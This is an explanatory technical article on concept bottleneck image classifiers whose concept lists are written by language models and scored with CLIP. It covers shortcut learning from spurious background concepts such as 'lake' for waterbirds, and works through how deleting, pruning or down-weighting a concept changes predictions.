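# Deleting Spurious Concepts from Concept Bottleneck Models Built with Language Models

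## What is a concept bottleneck model, and why would anyone delete a concept from it?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that works in two stages. The first stage scores an image on a list of named concepts, such as "webbed feet", "hooked beak" or "lake". The second stage computes the class from those scores alone. Since about 2022, researchers have often had a language model write the list and a second model do the scoring, instead of relying on experts and hand-labelled images.

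Because the concepts have names, a person can read them and object to any that don't belong. A birdwatcher who sees that the model uses "lake" to identify ducks knows that a lake is not part of a duck, and can delete the concept. Deleting it takes seconds, but the classifier may still rely on lakes afterward.

### A classifier that learned the background

Suppose that nearly every gull and duck in a photo collection sits on water, and nearly every woodpecker and warbler sits among trees. A network trained on these photos to tell waterbirds from landbirds can do very well by detecting water, because the background predicts the type of bird almost as well as the bird's appearance does.

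Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ systematically from them. The usual test cannot expose a shortcut because researchers split one collection at random into training and test images. Both sets show the same gulls on the same sort of water, so a rule based on water scores as well as one based on gulls. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

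In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the paper that named these models, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) measured how much a background shortcut can hurt accuracy. They cut birds of 200 species out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, so that all robins might appear against the sky. In the test images, they changed which background went with which species. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of these images, compared with 17.5% when it was trained and tested on the original photographs. The best CBMs misclassified 48.2%, which is still bad but considerably better than the ordinary network.

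That CBM had the advantage because of its concepts, which were 112 bird attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Many species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training, and none of the concepts described the background itself. Koh and colleagues warn that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to bring the same benefit. If "lake" were added to the list, the model could use the background as a shortcut through that concept. "Lake" would then be a spurious concept, one that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what makes the label correct.

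### Two stages and their notation

The notation here comes, with small changes, from Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. A pretrained network, the backbone, turns an image x into a vector of features f(x). A matrix W_c, with one row for each concept, turns the features into concept scores, W_c f(x). Each unit that outputs one of these scores is a concept neuron, and it carries the concept's name. A second matrix W_F, the final layer, has one row for each class and one column for each concept. It produces the class scores:

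class scores = W_F W_c f(x) + b

Here b holds one constant per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. To compute a class's score, the model multiplies each concept score by a weight, adds the results, and then adds the constant. People find these models readable because each concept's contribution to a decision is a single number. Designers usually also make the final layer sparse, so most of its weights are zero. Oikarinen and colleagues leave 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

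In a toy model, the class "waterbird" has weight 1.0 on "webbed feet" and 1.5 on "lake", all constants are zero, and "landbird" always scores 0. A photograph of a duck on a lake gets 0.8 for "webbed feet" and 2.0 for "lake", so "waterbird" scores 0.8 + 3.0 = 3.8 and the model classifies the photograph correctly. In a photograph of the same duck on a lawn, "webbed feet" stays at 0.8 but "lake" drops to −1.0, so "waterbird" scores 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7 and the model wrongly picks "landbird". With the weight on "lake" set to zero, "waterbird" scores 0.8 in both photographs, and the model classifies both correctly.

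### CLIP, and why language models write the list

Koh and colleagues trained their concept neurons on human labels and described the need for those labels as a drawback. Somebody must decide which concepts matter for the task and then record which of them each training image shows, and for most tasks nobody has done this.

CLIP removed most of the second job. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, using cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors). Training raises the similarity of the 32,768 true pairs and lowers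 it for the billion or so false ones. The trained networks can then measure how well a picture fits a phrase, even one that no labeller ever used. Radford and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by comparing them with descriptions of the classes, and matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples it was trained on. For a CBM, the similarity between a photograph and the words "webbed feet" can serve as a concept score, or as a target from which a concept neuron learns. But this similarity is between the phrase and the whole picture, and CLIP's training objective didn't require it to locate the feet.

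The list of concepts still had to come from somewhere. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, took concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) argued in *Language in a Bottle* that such databases cover too little for large or specialised tasks, so they asked the language model GPT-3 to describe each class. Oikarinen and colleagues also used GPT-3. In one of their three prompts, they asked for the things "most commonly seen around" a class. This is sensible if the aim is to recognise ducks in typical photographs, but it is very likely to add "pond" to the list of concepts.

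A CBM will use scenery if the list offers it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, trained one on bird pictures with a list that mixed bird attributes with stock words for places and objects. Among its top five concepts for "waterbird" were "harbor" and "lake", and among those for "landbird" were "forest" and "tree". (They had put the scenery words there on purpose, so this shows what the final layer does with such words and not how often a language model supplies them.)

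### Correcting one image or changing the model

Koh and colleagues studied a different kind of human correction, called test-time intervention, which changes concept scores for one image and leaves the model as it was. For example, a radiologist might see that what the model scored as a bone spur on an X-ray is an artefact of the image, and overwrite that score. The final layer then computes a new answer for that patient. In their simulation, supplying the true values of two of the ten concepts cut the error in grading knee arthritis from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

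Yuksekgonul and colleagues contrast it with a global edit, which changes how the model treats every image. Deleting a concept is a global edit. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) sets the same goal in terms of training data. It defines a "concept-level edit" as removing the unwanted concepts' labels from all training samples, and aims to obtain the model that training without those labels would have produced.

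Enouen and Galhotra argue for global edits because correcting one image repairs a surface error, and the same flaw returns with the next image. Intervening has a more basic problem when the concept is spurious. The radiologist's correction works because the concept score was wrong. When the duck sits on a lake, the score for "lake" is right, so an expert has no score to correct, and the error is in the weight the model gives that concept.

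Whether a weight counts as a fault depends on how the model will be used as well as on facts about birds. Enouen and Galhotra point out that an expert may want to keep a spurious concept if it will continue to predict well in practice. This might be true for a model used with a camera fixed over a harbour.

### The test sets, and worst-group accuracy

To test whether a deletion worked, researchers need images that break the usual pairing of spurious feature and label. Most of these images come from three collections.

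Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds are either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Bird type and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the test set, each bird type appears equally often on both backgrounds.

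CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. Sagawa and colleagues use hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and gender as the spurious feature. The correlation was already in the photographs, as only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Both tests remain in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both and on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

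An invented example shows why average accuracy is a poor measure on such data. Two classifiers label 2,000 bird pictures, with groups in the same proportions as in the training data. One uses only the background. The other uses the bird and labels 90% of each group correctly.

| Group | Images | Correct, background only | Correct, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 950 | 950 | 855 |
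| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Landbirds on land | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Average accuracy | | 95% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 90% |

The classifier that uses no information about birds has the higher average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst, correctly ranks it below the other classifier. Real networks fall between the two. The standard networks of Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. With two classes, random guessing would get about 50% in every group.

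The third collection, *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022), is designed for building tests. Liang and Zou started with photos in which annotators had listed the objects, then grouped the photos of each class by what else they showed, such as cats with sinks or dogs next to benches. This produced 12,868 overlapping sets of images across 410 classes. A researcher trains a model on some sets and tests it on others. In one of Liang and Zou's own tests, a standard classifier had to recognise dogs photographed near shelves. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 24.0% as the dogs in the training images were shown in surroundings less and less like those in the test images, with the number of training images held at 400.

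MetaShift results from different papers are usually not comparable, because the papers use the name for different tests. In one scenario that Yuksekgonul and colleagues make with MetaShift, every table in the training images comes with a dog, and the test tables have none. In another, every training keyboard comes with a cat. Enouen and Galhotra's "MetaShift" is a cat-versus-dog test with indoor or outdoor scenes as the spurious feature, built from another photo collection by the same method. In *HSFM* (2026), the training images show cats on sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, while the test images show both animals with shelves behind them.

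### What a deletion takes for granted

Deleting "lake" repaired the toy model because the neuron named "lake" responded to lakes and the other neuron did not. Either condition can fail in a real model.

A concept's name may not match what its neuron detects. In a language-generated CBM, no human has checked the concept scores against the images. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared concepts learned from models such as CLIP with expert annotations, and found that the two can differ considerably even when experts wrote the concept descriptions. Good classification does not rule this out, since a model can reach the right label through badly measured concepts. Human labels do not fully prevent the problem either. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang,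 2025) describes experiments in which concept neurons responded partly to the background, and others in which they still indicated a concept after the part of the image showing it had been covered. A user who deletes "lake" may therefore be deleting something else, and the neuron that tracks water may be further down the list under a name that raises no suspicion.

The other doubt is that deleting "lake" may not remove the background's influence, even if the "lake" score does measure lakes. Suppose that in the toy model "webbed feet" scores 0.8 when the duck is on the lake and −0.2 when it is on the lawn, because the score also partly reflects the water that usually surrounds webbed feet. Researchers call this extra information "leakage". With "lake" deleted, the duck on the lawn scores −0.2 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird". The model still gets it wrong because of the background, and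 the list has no scenery concept left to delete. Enouen and Galhotra count this as one of two ways in which removal fails. In the other, the model relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that the remaining ones are not enough to classify accurately.

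## Where do the concepts come from, and how does each get a score and a weight?

The toy model had "lake" on its list because the example needed it. A real language-generated CBM has anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand concepts, and whether "lake" is included depends on choices its designers made before a user sees the list. Label-free CBM is a good method to follow in detail because it makes these choices in separate steps. Oikarinen and colleagues prompt GPT-3 for concepts, filter the answers, train one neuron per concept, and fit the final layer.

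A "label-free" concept bottleneck model is trained without concept labels written by people, but its final layer still learns from class labels. *CLIP Free Label Free Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that these models get their concept annotations from CLIP or from a grounding model, which locates the part of an image that a phrase describes.

### Asking GPT-3

For every class, Oikarinen and colleagues use three prompts to ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses ("bird" is a superclass of "duck"). Each prompt starts with two worked examples, so that GPT-3 answers with a list of short phrases. When the examples were a goldfish and a beer glass, its list for a scuba diver included a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank.

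Each prompt is run twice because GPT-3's answers vary, and the answers for all classes go into one list. The final layer can therefore use any concept for any class. For example, if GPT-3 proposes "a pond" for ducks, a low score for "a pond" can count as evidence for a woodpecker.

Running the same prompts again can produce different concepts. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated the ImageNet list from scratch, they got 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523. Accuracy hardly changed (71.89%, against an average of 71.95%), but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could be quite different. A user who deletes a spurious concept from one model may not find it in another that the same people built in the same way.

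For CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, they used only the prompt about important features and did not ask GPT-3 what the birds are usually seen with. This produced a short list of 211 concepts.

### Filtering the list

The raw list contains duplicates, class names and things that never appear in the images, and five filters remove most of these. Oikarinen and colleagues show the whole process for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes (six kinds of animal and four of vehicle), for which GPT-3 supplied 177 concepts.

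| Filter | A concept goes if | Examples of what went | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Similarity to a class | similarity is above 0.85 | "a car", "animal", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Similarity to another concept | similarity is above 0.9 | "the ocean", "a street", "a food bowl" | 154 |
| Presence in the images | its five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | "legs", "long legs", "passengers" | 147 |
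| Match between neuron and name | similarity is below 0.45 | "a house", "a bed", "a wheel" | 142 |

The two similarity filters compare phrases with each other by converting each one to vectors with two text encoders, CLIP's and a general-purpose sentence encoder, and combining the cosine similarities. The presence filter compares phrases with images, and its cut-off rises to 0.26 for CUB and 0.28 for ImageNet. The last filter can run only after the neurons exist.

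Oikarinen and colleagues chose most of the filters' cut-offs by trial and error, looking for models that were easy to read. Accuracy would not have helped them choose, since a CIFAR-10 model scored 86.26% with all the filters and 86.56% with none. But the filters did change the explanations. The three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car" without filters, which restate the class without explaining it, and the largest were on "four wheels" and "a steering wheel" with them.

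No filter checks whether a concept belongs to the object. Enouen and Galhotra wrote such a check for a later stage, where they used the language model GPT-3.5 in place of a human reviewer. They asked it whether the concept is a physical or anatomical attribute of the object, and gave background scenery and co-occurring objects as examples of things that are not attributes.

By that test, the CIFAR-10 list kept several spurious concepts. Filtering removed "the ocean", "a street" and "a gasoline station" because they duplicated "the sea", "a road" and "a gas station", which then passed the remaining filters. The presence filter removed "legs" and "long legs", although the model has to recognise deer and horses. All three phrases that failed the length filter described animals' bodies, including one about the arrangement of a bird's toes. This is one small example, but the pattern makes sense,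 because scenery tends to have a short name and fill much of the picture, while body parts often need longer descriptions and take up less space.

### Training a neuron for each name

The next step is to learn W_c, the matrix that turns the backbone's features into concept scores. The training images aren't labeled with concepts such as "lake", so Oikarinen and colleagues use CLIP to compute the similarity between every training image and every concept name. For "lake", this gives the target, a list p with one number per training image. The neuron called "lake" also outputs one number per image, and these form a second list, q. W_c starts out random, and training adjusts it until q resembles p.

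They measure the resemblance with a function they call "cos cubed":

sim = (q̄³ · p̄³) / (‖q̄³‖ ‖p̄³‖)

The bar means each list has been shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The cube applies to each number separately. The rest is ordinary cosine similarity, so the result lies between −1 and 1. Training maximises the sum of this similarity over all concepts and stops when the similarity on held-out images begins to fall.

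Cubing makes the images with the highest scores count for more. Suppose the standardised CLIP scores for "lake" are 2 for two of ten photographs and −0.5 for the other eight. The cubes are 8 and −0.125. A neuron with the same pattern gets a similarity of 1. A neuron that responds equally strongly to one of the two high-scoring photographs and one of the other eight has an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.38 and a cos cubed similarity of 0.48.

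Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether the function identifies what a neuron does by trying it on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, whose roles were already known. Averaged over four sets of images, the function picked the right class name for 63% of the neurons, compared with 10% for ordinary cosine similarity. An older measure reached 77%, but it isn't differentiable, so gradient-based training cannot use it.

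After training, they drop every neuron whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45, a cutoff they chose by hand to judge whether a neuron is interpretable. The second neuron in the ten-photograph example would pass and keep the name "lake", although one of the two photographs it responds to most has a low CLIP score for lakes. Passing the filter therefore shows only moderate agreement with CLIP, whose own scores may be wrong.

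### Fitting a sparse final layer

With the backbone and W_c fixed, only the final layer W_F remains. Oikarinen and colleagues first standardise the concept scores, so that weights on different concepts are comparable, and then look for the weights that minimise

classification loss + λ [0.99 × Σ|w| + 0.005 × ‖W_F‖]

The classification loss (cross-entropy) is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct class of a training image. The part in brackets is an elastic net penalty, which combines the sum of the absolute weights with the Frobenius norm ‖W_F‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The absolute values account for nearly all of the penalty's effect. They add a fixed amount per unit of weight, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the classification loss by more than it increases the penalty. Oikarinen and colleagues adjust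 λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, until each class has 25 to 35 nonzero weights.

The sparsity penalty leaves 34,550 nonzero weights out of about 4.5 million in the ImageNet model. It lowers accuracy from 74.09% to 71.95%, but a person can't do much with the denser model. For one photograph of a poodle, the denser model's ten largest contributions accounted for almost none of the decision, and the rest was spread over more than 4,500 other concepts.

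The penalty can make a zero weight misleading. If "lake" and "reeds" have nearly the same scores on the training images, putting weight on both improves the predictions little more than putting weight on one, so the fit will often leave one of them at or near zero. A zero weight for "reeds" may therefore mean only that the fit used "lake" instead.

### Two pipelines that take scores straight from CLIP

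Yang and colleagues' method, LaBo ("language-guided bottlenecks"), uses longer descriptions. GPT-3 writes factual sentences about each class, which supply many more candidate concepts than the model will use. A selection function then picks a subset for each class. It rewards discriminative concepts, which CLIP matches to the images of few classes, and diversity, so that the subset covers what the candidates describe without repetition. The function is submodular, so a concept adds less value when the subset already contains similar ones.

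LaBo scores a concept by the similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and CLIP's vector for the concept sentence, so it trains no concept neurons. Training fits only a matrix of weights between classes and concepts, which starts with a 1 where GPT-3 proposed the concept for the class and a 0 everywhere else. So a sentence about ponds that GPT-3 wrote for ducks counts in favour of ducks before any training on labelled images. Selection doesn't protect against this, because the pond sentence is highly discriminative if nearly all the ducks in the training set are on ponds.

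Post-hoc CBM, from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, also works without training neurons when it uses CLIP. Each concept name becomes a text vector c, and the score of an image with features f(x) is

concept score = (f(x) · c) / ‖c‖²

This is a projection, and it measures how many copies of c fit into f(x) along c's direction. With f(x) = (3, 4) and c = (2, 0), the score is 6/4 = 1.5. Image features and text vectors have to live in the same space for this to make sense, so the backbone must be CLIP's image encoder. Label-free CBM works with any backbone, because its neurons learn to imitate CLIP's scores from whatever features they are given. (If a set of example images is available for a concept, Post-hoc CBM can instead train a linear classifier to separate images with the concept from images without it, and use the direction that separates them as c.)

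The final layer is again sparse, with the same 0.99 share for absolute values. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, this model reached 60.0% accuracy, while a classifier on the same CLIP features without a bottleneck reached 70.1%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues close most of that gap with an optional extra part, the residual predictor. They fix everything else and then train a second linear layer directly on f(x), whose output they add to the class scores:

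class scores = (final layer applied to the concept scores) + (residual predictor applied to f(x))

The combined model scored 69.1%. They report that the residual predictor mostly changes predictions the concept part was unsure about. But it bypasses the bottleneck and uses features that have no names. If f(x) contains information about lakes, the residual predictor can use it whatever the user does to the "lake" concept.

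### How scenery gets a large weight

Label-free CBM uses a prompt for things seen around a class, which is a direct request for context. Leaving out that prompt helps, but Post-hoc CBM shows that it isn't enough. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built their concept list from five relations in the ConceptNet database: what a thing has, is, is part of, has as properties and is made of. They did not include where a thing is found. They then trained models to recognise 20 kinds of object that are known to appear mostly alongside particular other things in the photo collection they used.

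The five concepts with the highest weights for "hair drier" were "shower", "bathroom", "toiletry", "plumbing fixture" and "toilet", none of which describes a hair drier. The top concepts for "skateboard" were "paved surface" and "person", followed by three words to do with shoes. For "car", "traffic circle" and "intersection" ranked above "car window". Other classes had more relevant concepts. The top concepts for "spoon" were nearly all words for cutlery or crockery.

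Nothing in the final layer's training marks "toilet" as a worse concept than "nozzle" for recognizing a hair drier. The layer is fit to concept scores and class labels, and the penalty per unit of weight is the same for both concepts. The fit therefore favors whichever concepts best predict the training labels per unit of weight. Suppose that in Waterbirds "lake" separates water from land backgrounds perfectly, and so gives the right label for 95% of the training images. If "webbed feet" gives the right label for only 85%, because feet are small and often out of sight, the fit will rely more on "lake". A better measurement of feet could reverse that, so a concept's weight depends partly on how well CLIP detects it.

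A concept's name has no effect on the fit. In the unfiltered CIFAR-10 model of Oikarinen and colleagues, the concept "a bed" had a small positive weight for "automobile", even though CIFAR-10 contains no beds. The "bed" neuron's output correlated with cars, and the final layer used that correlation.

Context can be a valid reason for a prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues also trained a model on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, where "snow" is a good reason to choose "snowy mountain" over "mountain". The same concept would be spurious in a model that distinguishes wolves from dogs. A pipeline that builds its concept list from class names alone cannot always distinguish these cases.

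### Spurious features that have no name on the list

If a hair drier model has "toilet" among its top concepts, a user can see the problem. The model may also rely on a feature that isn't on the list, which is harder to notice.

The simplest reason a spurious cue may be missing from the concept list is that nobody proposed it. GPT-3 receives the class names but not the training images, so it can only supply associations that are common in text. It may well suggest ponds for ducks, but it is unlikely to suggest a metal token in the corner of a scan as a sign of pneumonia, which was the sort of clue the X-ray network in the first section had learned. The land backgrounds in Waterbirds include bamboo forest, which few people would list among the surroundings of a warbler. A language model is least likely to guess artefacts like these, which come from how someone collected or assembled the data.

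Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 can miss important concepts, and suggest that such lists might work best when made with a human expert. They had in mind concepts that a model needs, such as the fine, hard-to-describe patterns that distinguish two species of snake. Leaving out a useful concept causes visible errors, but a missing spurious concept is harder to notice, because the model may do well on its test images and nothing on the list looks wrong.

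Filters can also remove names that GPT-3 proposed. The near-duplicate filter does this most often, usually without much harm. If it removes "the ocean", a user who wants to delete that concept can delete "the sea" instead. But the surviving name can be vaguer than the one removed. For CIFAR-10, the filter removed "a food bowl", which clearly belongs to a pet's surroundings, and kept "a bowl", which could be any kind of bowl. The filter compares only the names, so it has no information about which one better fits the training photographs.

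The other filters delete a concept without leaving a substitute. One deleted "truck driver" because the phrase is too similar to "truck", though a driver is not part of a truck and is the sort of co-occurring object that Enouen and Galhotra count as spurious. Another deleted "a house" because its neuron didn't match CLIP's scores well enough. Neither deletion changes the images or the backbone. If houses help to predict a class, f(x) can still carry that information, and any neuron that responds partly to houses can pass it to the final layer under the name of a different concept.

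A spurious concept may be listed under an unexpected name. In the models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the second-highest concept for "cup" was "coaster brake", which is part of a bicycle. Presumably CLIP's vector for the phrase partly reflects the kind of coaster used on a table. A user looking for table scenery would delete "table" and "dining table", both also in the top five, but could easily leave "coaster brake" alone or remove it as nonsense without realising what it did. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that their analysis can reveal a bias only if the right concept is in the list.

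A user can add a missing concept, but this takes more than editing a weight. In Label-free CBM, the user has to think of the concept, add a row for it to W_c, and refit the final layer.

### Concept selection in 2026

Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, generate candidate concepts with GPT-3, following the prompting strategy of Label-free CBM. They then run Grounding-DINO, a detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase names and gives the box a confidence score. A concept counts as present in an image if its score is above a threshold, and they keep each concept that is present in at least one training image.

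The procedure sets the threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses held-out images to keep an average loss below a chosen limit. It uses three losses. The first is high when the concepts kept for an image fit it poorly compared with the concepts of other classes, the second when they leave out much of what GPT-3 proposed for the class, and the third when they repeat one another. In one example, the procedure drops "yellow eyes", which GPT-3 had proposed for a bird that didn't have them. The full method also pastes image patches of rare concepts into other training images. On CUB, it reached 75.5% accuracy, against 63.4% for LaBo. On the worst class, it reached 25.0%, against 16.7%.

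This is a good defence against concepts that aren't in the picture, but it doesn't exclude a lake behind a duck, which a good detector will box with high confidence. None of the three losses separates parts of the bird from its surroundings, so whether "lake" gets onto the list still depends mostly on how the prompts are worded. The guarantee also assumes that new images are exchangeable with the held-out ones, which means roughly that they come from the same source. Photographs of ducks on lawns would break that assumption.

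*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) takes its candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder instead of a proposed list. The autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each feature vector from a few units in a large dictionary. Many of these units respond to a recognisable pattern, but they have no names at first. An ordinary classifier trained on the same backbone serves as a teacher. In each round, the method finds the images on which the small model differs most from the teacher, looks at the regions that the teacher uses and the small model doesn't, and adds the unit that best accounts for the remaining difference. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, one round added a unit for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws.

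The units are named last, when few are left, so an automated agent can test each guess, for example by editing an image to see whether a unit responds to colour or shape. On Imagenette and two of the other five image collections, 27 or fewer concepts were enough to reach 90% of the model's full accuracy. A person can check 27 names in a few minutes, but checking all 4,505 in the ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues would be impractical.

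Naming concepts after selecting them helps with spurious features, because a language model no longer has to propose them in advance. If the autoencoder has a unit for metal tokens and the teacher relies on metal tokens, the unit can enter the bottleneck and be named afterwards. But a feature without a unit in the dictionary still can't appear. Stammer and colleagues also warn that the method will reproduce any shortcut the teacher uses, because it selects whatever brings the small model closer to the teacher. They expect people to spot such shortcuts more easily in a short list. That seems plausible, but their main experiments measure accuracy, the number of concepts and how consistent the concepts are, and don't test whether people can find shortcuts.

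## What exactly changes when a concept is deleted or down-weighted?

When a user marks "lake" as spurious, several different calculations can follow, and they don't always lead to the same predictions. Most of them act on the final layer, whose formula for a single class k is:

class score k = Σ_j w_kj s_j + b_k

"Lake" affects the class only through the product of its weight w_kj and its score s_j, so setting either factor to zero removes it.

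### Setting a weight or a score to zero

The smallest edit, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues call pruning, sets one concept's weight to zero for one class:

w_kj → 0, for one class k

In their MetaShift test with tables and dogs, they prune "dog" for the class "table" and leave its weights for the other four classes unchanged. This makes sense when a concept is spurious for one class but useful for another. For example, a model that distinguishes keyboards from cats should still count "whiskers" towards cats, even if every keyboard in the training images had a cat on it.

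Pruning a concept's weight for one class can also leave part of a shortcut in place, because a prediction depends on the difference between class scores. Suppose "lake" has weight 1.2 for "waterbird" and −0.5 for "landbird". A lake score of 1 then shifts this difference by 1.7 towards "waterbird", and pruning the waterbird weight still leaves a shift of 0.5. Yuksekgonul and colleagues considered only positive weights in their editing experiments, so they would not have pruned the −0.5.

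Enouen and Galhotra ask the user to judge each concept for the whole task, and then zero its weight for every class:

w_kj → 0, for all classes k

Deleting the concept clears its whole column of W_F and removes the full 1.7. An acknowledged limitation is that this doesn't account for concepts that are spurious for only some classes.

A third option is to change the score. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a strainer that their ImageNet model classified as a "poke bonnet", a type of hat, because the neuron for "a hat" scored 2.70. They set that score to 0, and the prediction changed to "strainer". This corrected one image, but the same operation becomes a global edit if it applies to every image:

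s_j → 0, for all images

Setting the concept's activation to zero gives the same class scores as clearing its column of weights, because either change makes their product zero. Removing the neuron without changing the other weights also gives the same scores. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) prove this equivalence for linear final layers in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) makes the same point about networks with an encoder and a decoder, but adds that removing the unit hides that the concept ever existed. Even so, the concept has probably left detectable traces in the remaining dimensions.

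### A worked example

In this invented model, concept scores run from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present), and the constants are zero:

waterbird = 1.2 × lake + 0.6 × webbed feet

landbird = 0.8 × forest + 0.6 × perching feet

The table gives the waterbird score and then the landbird score for four photographs. Any concept it doesn't list for a photograph scores 0.

| Photograph | Concept scores | Unedited | "Lake" pruned | "Lake" pruned and weights normalised |
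|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on a lake | lake 1, perching 1 | 1.2 / 0.6, wrong | 0 / 0.6, right | 0 / 0.6, right |
| Waterbird in a forest | forest 1, webbed 1 | 0.6 / 0.8, wrong | 0.6 / 0.8, wrong | 1.8 / 0.8, right |
| Waterbird on a lake, feet unclear | lake 1, webbed 0.3, perching 0.4 | 1.38 / 0.24, right | 0.18 / 0.24, wrong | 0.54 / 0.24, right |
| Landbird on a lake, feet slightly unclear | lake 1, webbed 0.3, perching 0.8 | 1.38 / 0.48, wrong | 0.18 / 0.48, right | 0.54 / 0.48, wrong |

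Pruning "lake" corrects the predictions for both landbirds on lakes. It doesn't help with the waterbird in the forest, because that picture has no lake and the error comes from "forest", which the user hasn't marked. It also makes the model misclassify the third bird, which it had classified correctly because of the lake. That bird's feet are hard to see, and without "lake" the evidence from the feet slightly favors the wrong class.

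Part of the trouble is that the two classes no longer have comparable weights. The waterbird weights added up to 1.8 before the edit and add up to 0.6 after it, while the landbird weights still add up to 1.4. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore also test a version that rescales the weights the class has left:

w_kept → w_kept × (1 + ‖w_pruned‖₁ / ‖w_kept‖₁)

The symbol ‖w‖₁ means the sum of the absolute weights. Here the factor is 1 + 1.2/0.6 = 3, so the weight on "webbed feet" rises to 1.8, which restores the class's original total. The model classifies the second and third photographs correctly.

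The fourth photograph is misclassified again because the factor triples the effect of a mistaken score of 0.3 for "webbed feet". The more a class relied on the deleted concept, the larger the factor. If "lake" had held 90% of the weight, everything left would count ten times as much, including any errors and any information about water that had leaked into "webbed feet". The third photograph is also classified correctly only by luck. If the user also prunes "forest" and normalises the landbird weights, the weight of "perching feet" rises to 1.4, and this waterbird is misclassified, with a score of 0.54 for waterbird and 0.56 for landbird.

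Down-weighting keeps some of the concept:

w_kj → α w_kj, with α between 0 and 1

With α = 0.2, the weight on "lake" falls to 0.24, and the model gets every photograph right except the waterbird in the forest. This is better than pruning here, but a lake still counts as evidence of a waterbird. The user also has to choose α. Any value between 0.05 and 0.25 gives the same four predictions, but finding that range requires photographs in which bird and background don't match, which the user may not have.

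### Moving weight from one class to another

Oikarinen and colleagues edit their ImageNet model without deleting any concept. They look for an image on which the concept scores seem correct but the model still predicts the wrong class. They then choose a concept that should favour the right class, and move weight towards it:

w_right,j → w_right,j + Δw

w_wrong,j → w_wrong,j − Δw

The size of the shift depends on the gap Δa by which the wrong class leads, and on the margin m by which the right class should win:

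Δw = (Δa + m) / (2 s_j)

The factor of 2 accounts for the change in both weights. Margins are typically between 0.2 and 2. In one case, the model had classified a hamper as a shopping basket. The concept "made of rope or string" was chosen for the edit because hampers are more often woven than shopping baskets.

For the waterbird in the forest, the gap is 0.2 and "webbed feet" scores 1, so a margin of 0.2 gives Δw = 0.2. The weight on "webbed feet" becomes 0.8 for "waterbird" and −0.2 for "landbird", and "waterbird" now outscores "landbird" by 0.8 to 0.6.

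The same formula can down-weight a spurious concept. For "forest", it lowers the landbird weight from 0.8 to 0.6 and gives "waterbird" a weight of 0.2, which again produces scores of 0.8 and 0.6. With two classes, this halves the effect of a forest on the decision. With more classes, it has the odd side effect that a forest now raises the "waterbird" score relative to every class whose weights did not change.

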